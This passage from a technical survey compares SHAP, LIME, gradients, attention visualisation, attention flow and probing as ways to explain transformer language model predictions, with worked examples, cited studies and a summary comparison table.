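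Sampling error is not the main cause of the disagreement between methods. One dataset about criminal defendants had only seven features, so Kernel SHAP could use all 128 subsets of them and compute exact values. The other sampling methods ran until their results settled. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants.

In a separate study, 25 people each saw five pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows that an explanation is faithful to the model. Among 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, 7 resolved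 them using personal rules of thumb, 5 had no clear way to resolve them, and 2 suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce some confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Neely and colleagues, cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), compared attention with several attribution methods and concluded that agreement should not count as evidence of quality unless a correct answer is known.

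### Attention compared with attribution

Lopardo and colleagues proved how attention differs from gradients and LIME in a network with one attention layer and a linear output. Suppose the network has one head, a word's attention weight is α, and its value would add s to the score at full weight. The word then contributes α × s, but an attention chart shows only α. For long texts, LIME's number for the word is approximately

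1.5 × (α × s − α₀ × s₀)

where α₀ and s₀ are the corresponding numbers for the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. If α is 0.5, s is −2 and the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME gives −1.5, which correctly shows that the word lowered the score. If s is 0, LIME gives 0 however large the attention weight is.

The gradient in this network also contains α as a factor, which may help explain why attention agreed with gradients in the simpler networks that Jain and Wallace tested. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this relationship may not hold in deeper networks. They conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention weights. Their proofs support this for a single layer without a feed-forward network, but do not cover SHAP or show that LIME is faithful to a deep model.

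*Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) compares explanation methods, including SHAP, on BERT models that classify English and Italian tweets. One model wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 47.6 percentage points, while deleting any other word changed it by at most 1.1. SHAP assigned "woman" a score of 0.78, on a scale where the absolute scores for a text add up to 1. The attention maps were inconsistent. One head in layer 3 concentrated on "a", another head in the same layer did not, and heads in layer 10 focused on "smart" and "woman".

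Attanasio and colleagues judged SHAP and another word-removal method faithful, and advised against using attention to explain such classifiers. Their evidence is a handful of examples, and SHAP's results in them are mixed. In one tweet, the model split a slur into two tokens, and SHAP gave them scores of 0.52 and 0.28. But deleting the first token lowered the probability by only 0.2 points, while deleting the second lowered it by 35.6.

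This mismatch does not prove that SHAP was wrong, because deleting one word at a time is a poor test of SHAP when words interact, as they do in "not bad".

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* was less favourable to SHAP. On short film reviews, SHAP values varied between runs and with the choice of background data, and attention rollout often highlighted punctuation and the special token that feeds the classifier. Integrated Gradients looked best, but the test of faithfulness was whether the highlighted words seemed plausible, so the comparison is weak evidence.

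### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, asked whether attention could share SHAP's theoretical guarantees. They argue that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values because the weights from each position sum to 1. If a group's payoff is the total weight from its members, each member adds 1 to the payoff of any group it joins, so all members have the same Shapley value, even though words receive different amounts of attention.

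The argument assumes that when a word is missing, the attention it received goes to the remaining words. Without this assumption, raw weights can be Shapley values too. Any list of numbers is the list of Shapley values for a game in which a group's value is the sum of its members' numbers, because each member adds its own number to any group it joins.

Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game in which the players are the tokens in one layer and the payoff is the total flow through the players present. They calculate the flow once for the whole network and claim that blocking one token does not affect the flow through the others. If so, each token would add its own flow to any group, and that flow would be its Shapley value.

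*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 into the same later position, and that position's only outgoing pipe also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, but together they can still send only 0.5. A single calculation may therefore assign 0.5 to one token and 0 to the other, although the tokens are interchangeable and their Shapley values would be 0.25 each.

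Metzger and colleagues repair the result by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of these flows. They acknowledge that this makes the flows Shapley values by construction. In the counterexample, each token gets 0.5, so the payoff is 1, twice what the pipes can carry.

Neither version makes attention flow equal to SHAP for the prediction. SHAP's payoff is the model's output when only some inputs are known, while attention flow's payoff is an amount of attention. For "not bad", the flows could not include −0.4 because they are never negative, and they would not have to add up to the score of 1. Shapley's condition that a player who contributes nothing gets zero also applies only to the flow, so removing a token with no flow could still change the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for this payoff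 and recommend using attention flow alongside other explanations.

### Combining attention with Shapley values and probes

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, used attention within other explanation methods. In their most successful version, they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, counted negative gradients as zero and averaged the products over all layers and heads. The payoff for a group of words was the sum of these averages for the words in it, measured from the special token that feeds the classifier.

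The methods were tested on BERT by masking the words each ranked highest and measuring how far the output for the label fell. The table gives the average fall, so higher values are better.

| Method | Short film reviews | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights, added up | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Attention from the special token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same, multiplied by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
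| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |

In one test, attention combined with gradients did about as well as SHAP on short reviews and better on IMDb, but SHAP did better in the matching sufficiency test on IMDb. The combined method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SHAP needs many runs. The improvement over plain attention comes from the gradients and not from Shapley's formula, which returns the numbers it started with when the payoff is a simple sum. The comparison did not include randomly chosen words as a control.

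Eggen and colleagues also compared raw attention weights with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two words. In a few sample sentences, they found only weak and inconsistent correlations. A large attention weight between "not" and "bad" would therefore be poor evidence of the interaction of 3.2.

Their second method builds on concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each vector is the direction of a linear probe trained to recognise a concept such as stripes. The original method uses gradients to calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class, and reports the share of the class's images for which it would. If the step would raise the score for 140 of 200 images, the result is 0.7. Eggen and colleagues weight the calculation by the attention each part of the image receives. This connects a probe to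 the output, but the result describes a class of images. The gradient also predicts only the effect of a small step, not what happens when the concept is removed.

All these studies explain single classifications. A language model's answer consists of many predictions, one per token, and each can depend on earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that attributing an answer directly to the prompt misses the prompt's indirect influence through earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose 0.3 of the influence on an answer's final token comes directly from a word in the prompt and 0.7 comes from an earlier token of the answer, which gets 0.5 of its own influence from that word. The word's total share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Counting indirect influence improved the attributions they tested by up to 40% on average.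 However, their method discards negative influences, so it would miss a word that made the answer less likely.

### The methods side by side

None of these studies tests a probe against SHAP or attention on the same predictions. Eggen and colleagues used probe directions only in their image experiments, separately from the comparison with SHAP. Barez and colleagues treat input attribution and probing as separate families of methods. Comparing SHAP with a probe is difficult because SHAP scores words and a probe scores a property, but both could predict the result of the same intervention. Researchers could take many reviews that contain "not", remove the negation direction from the model's representation of each, and see whether the SHAP value of "not", its attention weight or the probe's score best predicts how far the output falls.

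| | SHAP | Attention visualisation | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much of the difference from the baseline does each feature account for? | How did this head weight the positions? | Can a classifier predict this property from this layer? |
| Access needed | Inputs, outputs and baseline data | Attention weights | Activations and labelled examples |
| Cost | Many runs of the model; exact values may need 2^n feature sets | One run | One run per labelled example, then training a small classifier |
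| About one prediction? | Yes | Yes, but only one step of it | Not without an intervention on that input |
| What a result establishes | A feature's average contribution under the chosen value function, within estimation error | Where the head drew its information from | The property is decodable from the layer on this kind of data |
| Commonest false inference | Removing a feature with a positive value would lower the output | The word with the largest weight was the reason | The network uses the property |
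| Check that would expose it | Remove that feature and run the model again | Remove the word or change its weight, and compare with other words | Remove or swap the property in the activations, and compare with random directions |
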